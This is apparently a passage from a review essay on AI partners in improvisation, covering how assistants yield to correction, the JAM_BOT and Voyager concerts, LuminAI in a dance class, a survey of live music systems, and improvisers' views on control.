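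Here too, the choice of simulated person affected how helpful the assistants were. Models trained purely to build well completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Assistants trained with those models were the least helpful. The most helpful assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of people with planning and built at about the speed of real people.

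Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with different helpers, in varying order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Its response to correction impressed them most. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

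The person led throughout, since only she had the blueprint. The assistant showed its intentions only through the blocks it placed, which was tolerable because anyone could remove a wrong block. Its quick response to a broken block is a good model of yielding, but the task isn't improvised. An assistance game assumes that the goal exists from the start and that the person acts on it. An improvising pianist may have no plan, and may discover that she wants to go to F sharp major only after hearing the accompanist's last chord. An accompanist that treated everything she played as evidence of a settled plan would be trying to infer a goal she didn't yet have.

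### Empowerment

Another approach is for the assistant to keep the person's options open without guessing what she wants. Empowerment measures how much a person's choice of action could affect what happens next. If A is her action and S′ the resulting state, then

empowerment = maximum of [uncertainty about S′ − uncertainty about S′ once A is known]

where the maximum is over all the ways she might choose between her actions. If every action has a certain result, this is simply log₂ of the number of different states she can reach.

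A cook in a narrow corridor can step forward, step back or stay where she is. She can reach three states, so her empowerment over one step is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If an AI cook stands in front of her, she can reach only two, and her empowerment falls to 1 bit. Unlike the headstrong agents in the ring kitchen, an agent trained to maximise her empowerment would get out of the way, even without knowing whether she was fetching an onion or a plate.

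Measuring the options open to a human partner has a serious weakness as a goal for the agent, because an agent that stands in a far corner and cooks nothing never blocks anyone. Measuring options several steps ahead helps, since passing the partner an onion increases what she can do later, but the measure still counts options she will never want. It may also discourage the agent from finishing anything, since a completed house leaves fewer possibilities than an empty site. When three people play, opening up options for one may close them for another.

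The problem is worse for an accompanist. Suppose we count a melody note as an option if it belongs to the current chord. A C major chord leaves three of the twelve pitches, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, while silence leaves all twelve, or log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits. An accompanist trained only to maximise this measure would stop playing. Empowerment is probably more useful as a penalty on an accompanist trained to play for some other objective, applied when it leaves the soloist too few options.

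### Designing levels and drawing together

In open-ended work, even the person may not know the goal in advance. For *Friend, Collaborator, Student, Manager*, Guzdial, Chen and colleagues (2019) built an editor in which a person and an AI take turns building a level for a game like Super Mario Bros. The person presses a button to end their turn, and the screen then scrolls to each of the AI's additions. The AI can only add things, while the person can also delete them.

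In the first study, 84 people each tried two of three AI partners. None was a clear favourite, and people deleted 60% of what their partners added. For a second study with 14 published game designers, the researchers built a partner that learned during the session. It received a small reward for each addition the designer kept and an equal penalty for each one the designer deleted. The designers deleted 45% of its additions, but the two studies also differed in their participants and in the editor, so the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from the drop.

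A person may keep an addition because the AI understood them or because they accommodated the AI, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. One designer was "looking for ways that make [the AI additions] legit" and changed his own design until they fitted. The system would have counted those additions as successes. The harmony score in music has the same flaw, which matters for any partner that learns from what people accept.

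Designers also wanted different things from the same program. Some treated it as an equal partner, some as a student who should copy their style, and some mainly as company. Others treated it almost as a manager. One said "I'll follow along with what it suggested", although nothing in the system had given the AI authority. So a person may hand over the lead willingly, which would be odd to call a takeover. Nine of the 14 designers preferred working with the AI and two preferred working without it, but only half felt that it was collaborating with them.

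The system showed its changes without explaining their purpose. Designers could ask a researcher for explanations, but only three did. Most made up their own, which were sometimes wrong. One assumed that the AI was trying to help the players, even though he had been told that it had no model of how the game works. The AI also failed to account for deliberate empty space. It kept putting ground into the gaps one designer had left for players to jump over, until he exclaimed "Quit filling in the gaps!" A soloist could have the same complaint about an accompanist who fills a rest left for effect.

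Guzdial and colleagues describe DuetDraw, a 2018 drawing program, as having one mode in which the person led and the AI assisted, and another in which these roles were reversed. Its developers tested it with thirty people, who always wanted to lead. They were happier when the program gave detailed instructions, and they wanted it to explain its intentions, but only when they asked. Their preference for leading contrasts with that of the designers who chose to follow their AI partner. Perhaps people are more willing to follow when nobody has assigned them the role.

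Who leads matters less when people can undo what the AI has done. Zhao, Rees and colleagues (2026) tested two tools that turn sketches into images with 30 participants. One tool completes the person's sketch before the image is made, and the other suggests new sketches afterwards. They found that contributions people could undo or choose between helped to balance the person's control with the system's initiative. A musician on stage cannot undo a chord the audience has already heard. Game and drawing studies may therefore overestimate how much initiative people would accept from a partner in live performance.

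*AI Drawing Partner* (2025) comes closest of these systems to joint improvisation. A person and an AI share a canvas and mostly take turns, but the person can draw while the AI is drawing. If the person gives negative feedback, the AI stops at once and displays a frowning face to acknowledge it. The evidence so far is a case study of ten sessions with one user, five abstract and five representational. In the puzzle experiment, people seemed to contribute more when the robot Simon stopped mid-reach, but this case study can't show whether the drawing AI's stopping on request has a similar effect.

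## Performances and classes observed over months

In most experiments so far, people spent between a few minutes and an hour with a machine. That is long enough to notice that it doesn't adapt to them, but too short to learn its habits or get tired of them. Artists and teachers who work with one system for months can do both, but their accounts are harder to check because the artist has often helped build the system, the developers keep changing it, and there is no control group.

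### A year's work on the JAM_BOT

Since 2024, Jordan Rudess, the keyboardist of the progressive metal band Dream Theater, has improvised in public with a music model called the JAM_BOT. He built it with Lancelot Blanchard and Perry Naseck, two graduate students at the MIT Media Lab. Taylor (2024) describes the process in *A model of virtuosity*. Blanchard started from an open-source music transformer, a network that predicts the next notes from the notes so far, much as a chatbot's model predicts the next word. Rudess then recorded variations on bass lines, chords and melodies in his New York studio, and Blanchard fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on this smaller collection.

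Rudess deliberately structured his improvising in the recordings so that the model would learn the style each piece needed, according to *The jam_bot, a Real-Time System for Collaborative Free Improvisation* (Blanchard, Naseck and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. So he was adapting to the machine months before he performed with it on stage.

The model could play a melody, supply chords or trade phrases with him, and Rudess chose between these roles. The developers changed its role by changing the music it received as context and the extra signals that steered it. The programme for the first concert, on 21 September 2024, which Arts at MIT's *Jordan and the jam_bot* (2024) gives in full, lists nine pieces, seven of them with the model. The last column of the table follows from how the parts were divided:

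| Piece | Rudess | Model | Who sets the harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead by Code | Chords and bass | Melody | Rudess |
| Synthetic Dreams | Alternates with the model | Alternates with Rudess | Each in turn |
| Symbiotic Rhapsody | Melody | Bass lines, guided by his melody | Mostly Rudess |
| Freeform Frequencies | Melody | Chords and bass | The model |
| Fugue in Digital Minor | Several melodies at once | Answers in the same style | Each in turn |
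| Veil of Truth | A composed song | A 16-bar solo at the end | The song |
| Whispers of the Machine | Joins for the finale | Begins alone, with its own chords | The model at first |

The player with the main melody, which musicians call the lead, doesn't always lead the other player. In "Lead by Code" the model had the melody but had to fit whatever chords Rudess chose. He could signal a chord with his left hand, since a low root note makes it clear which chord a player means. In "Freeform Frequencies" Rudess had the melody and the model decided the harmony. He was then much like the pianist whose accompanist stays in C major, except that he had agreed to the arrangement and could end it.

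Rudess had asked for a way to stop the model. Blanchard, who called Rudess "the mastermind of everything that's happening", told Taylor that Rudess needed to anticipate what the model was about to play. A screen showed him what was coming, and if he didn't want it, he could restart the generation or use a kill switch and take over.

Rudess and the developers decided most of who would lead in advance, piece by piece, and left the rest to controls that only he could operate. The JAM_BOT therefore never had to infer from his playing whether he wanted to lead. The drumming robot Haile and the virtual dancer LuminAI did have to infer this from what a person was doing, and both could get it wrong. Settling the lead beforehand was sensible for a concert with paying guests, but it meant the concert didn't test the harder skill of sharing the lead when nobody has assigned it.

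In *Enhancing Expressive Musical Conversation in the jam_bot*, Blanchard, Naseck and colleagues (2026) acknowledge part of this, writing that their earlier arrangements limited musical conversation by constraining tempo, form or roles. They added a training method for free call and response at varying tempos. They also made the model represent how hard each key is struck, so loudness could serve as a cue for the first time. Because this extra information makes the model's sequences longer, they sped the model up, and they corrected for the delay of the instruments that play its notes. They measured the speed and the timing correction, and provided music samples for readers to judge the rest. Free call and response loosens the form, but it is still turn-taking, so the model does not have to share the lead while it and its human partner play at the same time.

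Blanchard and Naseck (2025), in *The JAM_BOT*, planned to repeat parts of the first concert at a music technology conference, and Rudess played with the system at a summit on AI and music at Berklee in 2026. MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Research Joins the Stage* (2026) announced two concerts at MIT on 3 October 2026, in which the model would also generate music for a chamber choir while the choir sang. In this new arrangement, the choir follows the model by singing what it has just generated, and Rudess can lead the singers only by influencing the model.

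### How far to trust one artist's account

Nearly everything known about the JAM_BOT comes from people with a stake in it. Rudess is an author of the main paper, and the university's own writers produced the longest description of the first concert. The claim that the concert received "critical acclaim" comes from the developers. *The JAM_BOT*, Naseck and Blanchard's entry for an industry award, reports that they have submitted a provisional patent and lists several products the system could become, though they have no direct plans to sell it. The MIDI Association's *Jordan Rudess Brings MIT’s JAM_BOT to Life* (2026), on the Berklee performance, praises the system as a creative partner but does not test whether it is one.

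In an outside review, *The Jam-Bot Livestreams*, Nixon (2026) gave the October concerts four stars and called the dialogue between Rudess and the model fascinating. A critic can judge whether the music was good, but it is much harder to hear whether the model was responding. Listeners couldn't tell the live piano duets from the ghost ones.

The stage design may have made this even harder. Naseck built a sculpture of petal-shaped panels behind Rudess that moved according to what the model was playing and what it was about to play. It swayed gently when Rudess took the lead and opened and closed like a flower during slow chords. These movements gave the audience cues similar to the nods that jazz players exchange. But audiences found the robot Shimon more responsive when it and the pianist could see each other, and a moving sculpture could likewise make a model seem more responsive than it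 is.

The most believable parts of the record are those that don't promote the system. Rudess told the audience after a Bach-like duet that it had been "a whole lot of fun and really, really challenging". He also wanted a kill switch, and the developers wrote that their own earlier designs were restrictive. Together, these suggest that a very skilled player could steer the system with effort, which is still impressive.

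Rudess's sense of a dialogue is weaker evidence, because the model learned from his recordings, and dancers had felt that they led a robot arm even though it only replayed movements they had given it. An anecdote from Joseph Paradiso, who heads the research group, is more useful. When he played a simple chord sequence, the model improvised melodies in Rudess's style that fit the chords, so at least one other person could lead it. A log of how often Rudess restarted the model or cut it off, and what it was about to play each time, would be better evidence than any of the testimony. It would also show whether he needed the controls less over the months.

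### Voyager and the absence of a veto

George Lewis, a composer and trombonist, built Voyager in the 1980s. His essay *Too Many Notes* (2000) describes a program that analyses an improviser's playing and responds to it, but also generates music from its own internal processes and can perform without a human partner. The design has no leader or follower. The musician has no pedal, cue or veto button, and can influence the program only by playing.

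Lewis gives cultural reasons for this as well as musical ones. He argues that people build their ideas about what music is into the software they write. A program that waits for instructions is built on the idea that a musician commands and an instrument obeys. Lewis wanted Voyager to embody African American practices of improvisation, in which several strong voices can sound at once without any having to give way. If the machine makes decisions that the human has to take into account, the two can negotiate in sound instead of the human just triggering responses.

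He also told Communications of the ACM that few AI systems improvise with live musicians because Western music has always been biased towards composition over improvisation. The number of systems has grown a good deal since he began, but many still give the machine a supporting role.

A program that is free to ignore its partner could easily become no more responsive than a recording. Voyager may avoid this because part of what it plays depends on the human. It is difficult to tell from the outside how large that part is at any moment, though a test like the forced key change, with the musician switching phrases at random moments, would give an estimate.

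In 2021, more than thirty years after Voyager's first version, Neil Leonard of Berklee College of Music produced a series of Lewis's concerts with it in Boston. A machine that isn't subordinate to its human partner can evidently interest its maker and concert producers for far longer than any trial has lasted. It is less certain that other musicians would want to play with it for that long, since those who dislike being resisted presumably don't come back. Rudess and Lewis both consented to a machine that sometimes leads, but Rudess could withdraw his consent in the middle of a phrase, while a musician playing with Voyager gives it for the whole performance.

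### Variations on an orchestra

The composer Tod Machover, also of the MIT Media Lab, took a position between these two in his symphony *already and not yet*, which is about democracy in danger. The Boston Symphony Orchestra premiered it in October 2026 under Kent Nagano. In Opera of the Future's *already and not yet* (2026), published before the premiere, Machover explains that the symphony's live AI system becomes prominent in the second and third movements. In the second, it creates variations on solo lines that pass through the orchestra, to bring out the differences between the players. In the third, it draws in the whole orchestra and, if all goes well, extends the sound from the stage into the hall.

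Machover told the Boston radio station WBUR that the system always produces a variation or extension of what a musician is playing, but "exactly what it's going to do I do not have complete control ...". MIT News' *AI takes the stage with BSO musicians* quotes the interview. A machine that can only vary what a player has just played can't easily pull her into another key, but it could still distract her or drown her out.

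The arrangement is safer still because the orchestra plays from a score. A violinist can't respond to the AI by playing new material, so almost all the influence on the notes runs from the orchestra to the AI. The piece is therefore a good setting for a machine to improvise in, but a limited test of joint improvisation.

Press coverage focused more on the work's meaning than on who adapted to whom. *The Boston Globe* reported that the system listened to the players and added improvisations, according to MIT News' *As AI fears rise, a composer puts it on stage*. MIT News' *How an orchestra’s experiment with AI can make for a better democracy* summarises a piece by Mark Swed of the *Los Angeles Times*, who wrote that the score treats musicians "as creative artists" and that the symphony "doesn't trust the heartless machines for answers". That is high praise for a composer who wanted technology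 to serve the players, but it is a critic's interpretation. The players' own opinions of the system would be more relevant to the question of control.

### A pianist, a composer and a computer

*Musical and Meta-Musical Conversations*, by the composer Oded Ben-Tal and the pianist David Dolan, is partly written as a dialogue between the two. Ben-Tal built the AI system, and Dolan, who improvises with it, is frank about its faults. Dolan knew little about music technology and came to the first session expecting to prove that the idea wouldn't work. Some moments felt to him like real dialogue, which surprised and alarmed him.

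The system contains no rules about keys, chords or regular beats. Once a second it collects the notes that are sounding most strongly, and it sorts the gaps between Dolan's notes into a few typical lengths. About a dozen separate modules turn this information into sound. One of them works roughly like this:

1. Take the current typical gaps, say 0.25 and 0.5 seconds.
2. Add a gap one and a half times the longest (0.75 seconds) and a very short one (0.1 seconds).
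3. Pick one of the strongest notes at random and play it with a plucked-string sound.
4. Pick a gap from the list, with some likelier than others, wait that long, and repeat from step 3.

Ben-Tal added the long and short gaps in the second step because the module had sounded like idle noodling without them. The rule is simple, but it would handle a sudden change of key rather well. If Dolan moved from C major to F sharp major, the module would start drawing its notes from the new key within about a second, sooner than a chord model whose next four beats are already set.

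Yet Dolan complains that the system doesn't respond well to dramatic changes, where a human partner would recognise the start of a new section. Both observations can be true, because a partner can take up the new notes at once but carry on with the same sort of texture. The system would score well on a test that counts the beats until the harmony fits again, even at a moment that the musician experienced as a failure. Ben-Tal agrees that the system listens only to the local context, and he would like it to detect sections and longer lines.

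When the system did seem to grasp what Dolan was doing, there was sometimes a simple explanation. In one session he broke without warning into a fugue-like texture in three parts, and the computer added a suitable fourth, which "felt like magic". Ben-Tal points out that some modules transform the sound of the piano, so their output grew louder and denser when the piano did. He thinks the modules that generate new notes also worked well there. Still, much of the apparent understanding came from the system transforming Dolan's own sound and playing it back.

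On other occasions the musical understanding came from Ben-Tal, a composer with decades of experience, and not from the computer. He sits at the computer during performances, switching modules on and off, usually with three to five running, and adjusting settings such as how many of the strongest notes to use. One module he had written takes a snippet of the piano and repeats it in altered forms, but he disliked its sound and rarely used it. Then he heard Dolan play a motif of short, detached notes, realised the module would suit it, and turned it on.

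Dolan suggests that the duo is a trio. Ben-Tal accepts this but calls it an unequal trio, in which he has overall control of the system and Dolan mostly leads the music. An audience might not realise this, since it sees two people, each working at a machine.

The collaboration improved over the months, and Dolan noticed progress from session to session, as he would with a student. He wondered how much came from Ben-Tal's changes to the code, how much from Ben-Tal's choices on stage, and how much from his own unconscious learning of the computer's patterns. The paper can't separate these causes, but a fairly simple experiment could. If Dolan returned to the earliest version of the program after a year, with the same modules running throughout, any improvement over the first session would be his own.

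He also says that, even after practice, he can tell when he and the computer are at cross purposes but not why, or what to do about it. With human partners, he can feel when one of them is out of tune with the other, and he knows how to recover. Users of many of the systems described so far could probably make the same complaint, but a short trial would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because newcomers expect not to know what to do.

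In improvised theatre with language models, people also select and deliver the machine's contributions. In shows by the company Improbotics, which played for a month at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in 2023, one actor speaks lines written by a language model and received through a headset. An operator tells the model what is happening in the scene and chooses which of its suggestions to pass on. The actor decides how to deliver the line, and the rest of the cast has to make sense of it. When a line gets a laugh, the operator's choice or the actor's timing may deserve much of the credit, and the audience never hears the lines the operator rejected. These shows are good evidence that actors can use a model's odd suggestions, but they don't test whether a model can judge when to speak.

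### Three months with LuminAI in a dance class

Students' reactions are a useful check on professional artists' enthusiasm, because the artists choose their machines while students mostly have to work with what the teacher brings in. In *LuminAI*, Trajkova, Knowlton and colleagues followed ten undergraduates and their teacher through three months of an improvisation course at Kennesaw State University, near Atlanta. The students had between 4 and 18 years of dance experience. Each 75-minute class included 30 to 35 minutes with LuminAI, the projected dancer that had confused people in the turn-taking experiment by unexpectedly taking the lead. In the class it worked as a follower, responding to what the students did. The students filled in a questionnaire at the end of every class and wrote two longer reflections, and the teacher kept a log and gave an interview.

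The students took turns with the system. If ten of them shared the time equally, each would have danced with it for only about three minutes per class, no longer than the shortest trials in the earlier experiment. The course added repetition, days between sessions to think, and the chance to watch other people try.

Many students were disappointed at first because the system froze and missed much of what they did. It could not track fast movements or work on the floor, and it lost anyone who left a marked-off area. The teacher recalled that the students took a while to realise this, and then "they started adapting their movement to what the AI could actually read". They slowed down, stayed in range and made their gestures simpler and clearer.

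LuminAI was supposed to follow, but the people did most of the adapting. No one designed it to set the tempo, and it never proposed one, but its camera worked better with slow dancing, so the dancers slowed down. One student objected, "I really think it should be AI cooperating with me". That complaint describes a kind of takeover, though an unusual one, because LuminAI had no direction of its own to impose. It limited what the students could usefully do, and they chose within those limits. An experimenter who filmed only the final weeks would have seen an attentive virtual dancer and might have missed how much the students had given up to accommodate it.

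Some students still benefited from the arrangement. One realised while dancing with LuminAI that their improvising was very repetitive, and felt encouraged to branch out. Another at first stopped whenever the system froze, but later worked its pauses into the dance. A third described moving from scepticism to being comfortable trying new things. Improvisation teachers also commonly use constraints, and might ask students to dance slowly for an afternoon, but they choose a constraint for a reason and can lift it.

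Other dancers got little from the AI or ignored it. One paid no attention to it because it didn't pick up what they were doing, and found the other dancers a much better source of ideas. Another felt that it "put a lock on my expressiveness". Participants in laboratory studies can seldom ignore the AI, since they are there to interact with it. Holding a dancer's attention is also harder in a class with nine other people.

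Readers can't count how many students belonged in each group, because the paper numbers its dancers up to 12 although ten took part, and it credits several remarks to one dancer in one place and a different dancer in another. The quotations show the range of reactions but aren't reliable evidence of how any one student changed.

Several students thought that LuminAI had improved. One wrote that its movements "were starting to look like actual dances", and others felt that they were teaching it. The system builds its responses from what people do in front of it, so it will dance more clearly once a class has learned to move clearly. Trajkova and colleagues add that it had no underlying model meant to learn particular styles. The students may therefore have partly mistaken their own improvement for the system's, much as Dolan couldn't tell his progress from the computer's.

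Talking to each other helped the students, one of whom had assumed "it was just me who couldn't get the AI to respond well" until a discussion showed that everyone was struggling. People who use a system alone for ten minutes can't find out that others are struggling too, so short studies may make the system's faults look like the participants' clumsiness, especially to the participants. By the later weeks, the students were comparing strategies and learning about their own habits by watching classmates.

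The teacher was less enthusiastic about LuminAI than the students who came to like it. Her work shifted from guiding the dancing to designing exercises in which LuminAI could be useful, and she found that it took a lot of focus and didn't fit easily into many of her ideas. It worked with one person at a time, which pulled individuals out of the group. Some students had valued the trust they had built in a room without technology, and felt watched when the system arrived. The teacher's opinion of LuminAI rose as she saw excitement grow in the last weeks, but she judged that it did "not compare to improvising with a real partner at this point". The term ended with a live improvised performance with LuminAI, which the class managed with effort. One dancer described the strain of attending to the agent and fellow dancers while also trying to have a stage presence.

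The teacher also collaborated on the research, which could have made students reluctant to criticise the system. The researchers told students that taking part would not affect their grades and did not let her see the raw answers during the analysis. Many of the comments were sharp, which suggests that students spoke freely. A bigger weakness is that the study had no parallel class without LuminAI. Students who spend three months improvising, writing about it and watching each other would probably become less repetitive anyway.

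Trajkova and colleagues recommend that future versions switch between leading and following, and cite the turn-taking experiment as evidence that dancers prefer this. But most participants in that experiment preferred the version that didn't take turns. The diaries suggest that the system first needs to see quick steps and floorwork, so that the dancers can stop accommodating its camera. Only then could researchers find out whether the dancers want it to lead.

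## Surveys of systems and interviews with improvisers

LuminAI would join a minority of systems if it learned to lead as well as follow. In their 2026 survey of 184 live music systems, Kim and colleagues classed 60% as reactive, meaning the user initiates and the system responds. Another 37% both respond and initiate, and only 3% mainly take the initiative. Researchers know less about whether improvisers want most systems to be reactive, because most of the improvisers they have asked about good partners were describing other people.

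### How the survey counted systems

The survey took 153 systems from papers and 31 from YouTube videos. The researchers began with 34 papers they considered central. In June 2025 they searched the proceedings of conferences on human–computer interaction, AI and computer music, and kept 117 of the 731 candidates they found. They collected the videos in July by checking the first 20 results for searches such as "AI jam session". To be included, a system had to work in real time, contribute to a musical result, and either learn from data or involve some chance. Newer systems such as *LiveBand* and StreamMUSE came too late to be included.

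Six of the researchers drew up categories from the central papers and refined them as they read the rest. They ended with 165 labels under 31 headings, such as the user's role and who takes the initiative, and then labelled every system again. Two people labelled each of 19 systems and agreed 89.77% of the time. Only one person labelled each of the other 165 systems.

That agreement is high, but the check is weak evidence about rare labels. Only six systems counted as mainly taking the initiative, and a random sample of 19 would miss all six about half the time. The figure also doesn't seem to correct for chance agreement.

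The labels also depend on how developers describe their work. The survey describes the JAM_BOT as swapping roles with Jordan Rudess during a performance with no set structure, but the programme for the system's first concert fixed most of the roles for each piece.

### Who plays the tune and who takes the initiative

| What the survey recorded | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User plays the main material | 118 of 177 | 67% |
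| User accompanies | 8 of 177 | 5% |
| Agent plays the main material | 47 of 182 | 26% |
| Agent accompanies | 59 of 182 | 32% |
| System only reacts | 108 of 180 | 60% |
| System reacts and initiates | 66 of 180 | 37% |
| System mainly initiates | 6 of 180 | 3% |

The totals differ because some papers don't cover every heading. A system can also have several roles, so the user and the agent may both play the main material. The percentages don't measure use or quality, because every system counts equally, whether it is Voyager or a prototype that one student tried for an afternoon.

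The survey defines the "lead" as whoever plays the main material, so it would count Rudess as leading in "Freeform Frequencies", although the model decided the harmony. The figures on initiative come closer to showing which partner's choices shape the other's. Agents play the main material in 47 systems, but users accompany in only eight, so very few systems have a human accompany a machine soloist. In most of the 47, the person presumably does something else, such as trading solos or turning gestures into sound.

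Only 5% of the surveyed systems used turn-taking, and another 12% switched between alternating and playing together. This seems to conflict with the finding by Scarlatos and colleagues that nearly all earlier real-time systems avoided tight coupling. The results probably differ because the survey is broader. In the survey, 64% of systems are in a class where both sides play continuously, and that class includes intelligent instruments, which sound while someone plays them. Such an instrument can work without anticipating the player, as when a synthesiser responds to a knob.

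Kim and colleagues also point out mismatches between what designers value and what they build. Personalisation is a common aim, but 64% of systems never adapt to their user, and only 3% keep adapting from one session to the next. Among systems with a stated technical priority, 85% emphasise speed and 12% coping with mistakes or surprises. The researchers ask whether an agent should smooth over a musician's wrong note or treat it as a new idea, and who should decide. They suspect that a model trained too faithfully on one player could remove the tension that makes improvising with someone else worthwhile. Only ten systems came with a discussion of economic effects, and half of those discussions mentioned the fear that machines would replace performers.

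### What dancers want from each other

The team behind LuminAI studied human partners because its earlier attempts to vary when the agent led and followed had mostly made people's experience worse. For *Exploring Collaborative Movement Improvisation Towards the Design of LuminAI*, Trajkova, Long and colleagues (2024) ran focus groups with 24 dance students, who had danced for 14 years on average. Three groups of six each covered two topics, and three separate pairs covered a seventh topic. Two dancers at a time improvised together, without LuminAI, for five to eight minutes in a game that a dance professor had designed, and then the group discussed it.

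Most improvisers said they hadn't planned their movements. A sore knee, a good mood or the lines on the floor could change what they did, and so could a partner's speed or breathing. They slowed down to hand over the lead. Stillness could mean a reset, while repetition could mean that something new was needed. Eye contact and touch were rare but often marked a change that both partners had accepted.

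Trajkova and colleagues suggest that LuminAI could treat slowing, stillness or repetition as a cue to introduce a new idea. The turn-taking version already became more likely to lead when a person stood still, and several people found it awkward. In the later dance course, students slowed down because the camera lost track of fast movements, so an agent that treated slowness as an offer of the lead would have taken over because of its own camera's limits.

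The dancers valued a partner who noticed them and built on what they did, and one described a bad session as "two solos". But they didn't want a partner who only followed. One said that when a partner just follows, "it's harder to combine your different ideas", and another said that being watched a lot puts pressure on a dancer. A machine that only reacts might well disappoint these dancers, though the researchers acknowledge that people may expect something different from an AI. The professor had worked with most of the students and often tells her classes to keep noticing their partners, so some of the answers may repeat their training.

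In one exercise, the researchers told pairs to notice who was leading, and every pair ended up mirroring. Dancers said that the instruction made them overthink, and one worried that her partner would feel bad if she didn't follow. Asking dancers to keep judging who is leading may therefore make them copy each other more than they otherwise would.

### Six experts and one author's proposals

Hu interviewed a contemporary dancer, a jazz pianist, a live coder (who makes music by writing and changing code on stage), an electronic composer and two contact improvisers, each for one to two hours. All had improvised for at least ten years. Hu sorted their remarks into eight themes and followed each theme with a proposal for AI. The proposals are Hu's, and some follow from the remarks much more closely than others:

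| What the improvisers said | What Hu proposes for AI |
|---|---|
| Judging each move as good or bad breaks the flow | Put off evaluating its output |
| Knowing that a performance will end makes people bolder | Represent the fact that the moment will end |
| They improvise for fun and get bored with repetition | Pursue its own sense of what is interesting |
| Good partners notice when someone is struggling and give them room | Model the partner's state and boundaries |

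The last proposal is close to what the experts described. The pianist, for example, plays more simply when another musician is struggling. The first proposal is much weaker. People stop judging themselves because self-consciousness makes them hesitate, and a chord model doesn't have that problem. ReaLchords used its reward models only in training, so it already performs without scoring each chord.

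Hu asked the experts how they imagined improvising with an AI partner, but the quoted answers are all about people. Some quotations seem to be attributed to the wrong speaker, since the dancer is quoted as talking about not looking at the piano keys. The quotations are therefore better evidence of the range of opinions than of what any one expert thinks.

One of the contact improvisers said that teachers of the form tell dancers they may say no or break away, and she thinks this makes people more adventurous once they feel comfortable. Hu also describes an AI folk fiddler built by Benford and colleagues. Its human partners set beforehand how loosely it would play and used simple cues of intensity during the performance, which helped them feel safe enough to experiment. Rudess's kill switch may have worked in the same way. If so, a reliable way to refuse could make musicians more willing to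 let a machine lead, and a designer who removed it to encourage equality might make the partnership less equal.

### Musicians on losing control to a machine

Musicians who have worked with AI can mean different things by control. *Navigating relational agency in AI feedback musicianship* (Wang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes five performances by two of the researchers, Yichen Wang and Charles Martin, on instruments they built themselves. Wang's instrument feeds the output of a neural sound generator back into its input. Martin's combines a synthesiser and a touch-pad with a network that was trained on how he moves the controls and can take them over a tenth of a second after he stops. Each answered four questions in writing, including when the instrument was "leading", and they then compared their answers in recorded discussions.

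At first, Wang felt in control when her sound was changing, and Martin felt in control when his was stable. By the fifth performance they had swapped views, although they thought the instruments behaved as before. In a sparse passage of the fourth performance, Martin heard tight control, while Wang felt she needed to regain it. They eventually dropped the distinction between leading and responding because they most liked the moments when control seemed spread among players and instruments.

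This is one duo analysing its own words, but it gives reason for caution about single ratings of control, like those in the tests of ReaLJam and GAPT. One musician might give a high rating because the system did what she expected, and another because she could make it change. Martin's account also shows that a machine can give way instantly and still be demanding to play with. His network did so whenever he touched the controls, so he had to keep tapping to hold a sound, and the network could make only short interruptions.

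In *Live Music Models*, users who steered the music with text seemed fairly relaxed about having only partial control. One said the model was "meeting you half way", and another compared it to a cook working with the ingredients he gave it. A guitarist in *CrowdForge* (2026), who improvised alongside AI-generated music that the audience helped to steer, was more bothered by the loss of control and reported that "all the agency is taken away from me". But the guitarist also called the moments when everything fitted together magical. The audience had some of the control the guitarist lost, so the complaint isn't only about the AI.

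Other musicians reject the idea of an AI partner altogether. In *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design* (Krol, Llano Rodriguez and Loor Paredes, 2025), five trained musicians composed short pieces, either with each other or with a model that reharmonised what they played. Afterwards the group strongly resisted calling AI a collaborator. They said that it had no empathy and that making the choices was the part of composing they wanted to keep. One welcomed disagreement from a person but thought a machine had no "right to have an opinion". Making the model better at music wouldn't answer that objection. The group wanted a tool whose share of the work they could adjust. These findings may not apply to improvisation, because a composer can discard a suggestion before anyone hears it.

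In *Improv and AI*, the improv performer Hines says he thinks many proposed uses of AI in theatre "feel like gimmicks" that add spectacle without affecting what the actors are doing. He isn't opposed to AI in principle, and he enjoyed a show in which a performer put AI clones of himself on stage. But he would find an AI that never influenced the scene as pointless as one that spoiled it.

### Why most systems only react

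The survey's 60% share of reactive systems partly reflects which systems it counted, so it doesn't by itself show that musicians don't want machines to lead. Developers presented 71 of the systems as tools, and an instrument usually shouldn't start playing by itself. But tools can't account for all the reactive systems. Even if all 71 were reactive, as well as the seven systems that the survey didn't classify as tools or partners, at least 30 of the systems presented wholly or partly as partners would also be reactive. Anyone can find the actual number by filtering the survey's public database for partners.

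Users' wishes clearly explain some cases. The survey describes Channel-AI, which suggests settings to engineers mixing live sound. The engineers feared losing their jobs and their authority over the result, so the developers made it act only when asked, gave it five levels of automation and made every suggestion reversible. Sound engineers aren't improvisers, though, and the dancers' dislike of pure followers suggests that some improvisers want a partner that takes initiative.

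Technical limits are not an obvious explanation, because it is easy to make a machine take the initiative. Voyager did so in the 1980s, and LuminAI could lead by replaying stored gestures. It is harder to lead while responding to the partner. Reinforcement learning against fixed melodies gives a model no practice at this, but that can't account for the field as a whole, because only about 5% of the systems with a recorded training method used reinforcement learning.

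Researchers' caution is the possible cause with the least evidence, since papers describe what developers built and seldom what they decided against. Interviews with developers about abandoned features would help. The causes may also be hard to separate. For example, users disliked it when LuminAI's agent led, which gave its developers reason to be cautious, but users may have disliked it because the agent led badly.

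Asking improvisers what they want from an AI partner isn't enough, because people often choose something else when they play. Most of ReaLJam's testers found the music more interesting with the chords hidden, but then chose to see them. One of the musicians who had resisted AI as a collaborator later spent two weeks with Krol and colleagues' tool and thought that "little bits and pieces" of its output could be remarkable. He could still decide what to keep, so he hadn't necessarily changed his mind about who should be in charge. Choices made while improvising can also mislead, because an AI that follows is easier to enjoy in the first three minutes, and most people in LuminAI's turn-taking experiment preferred whichever version they tried second.

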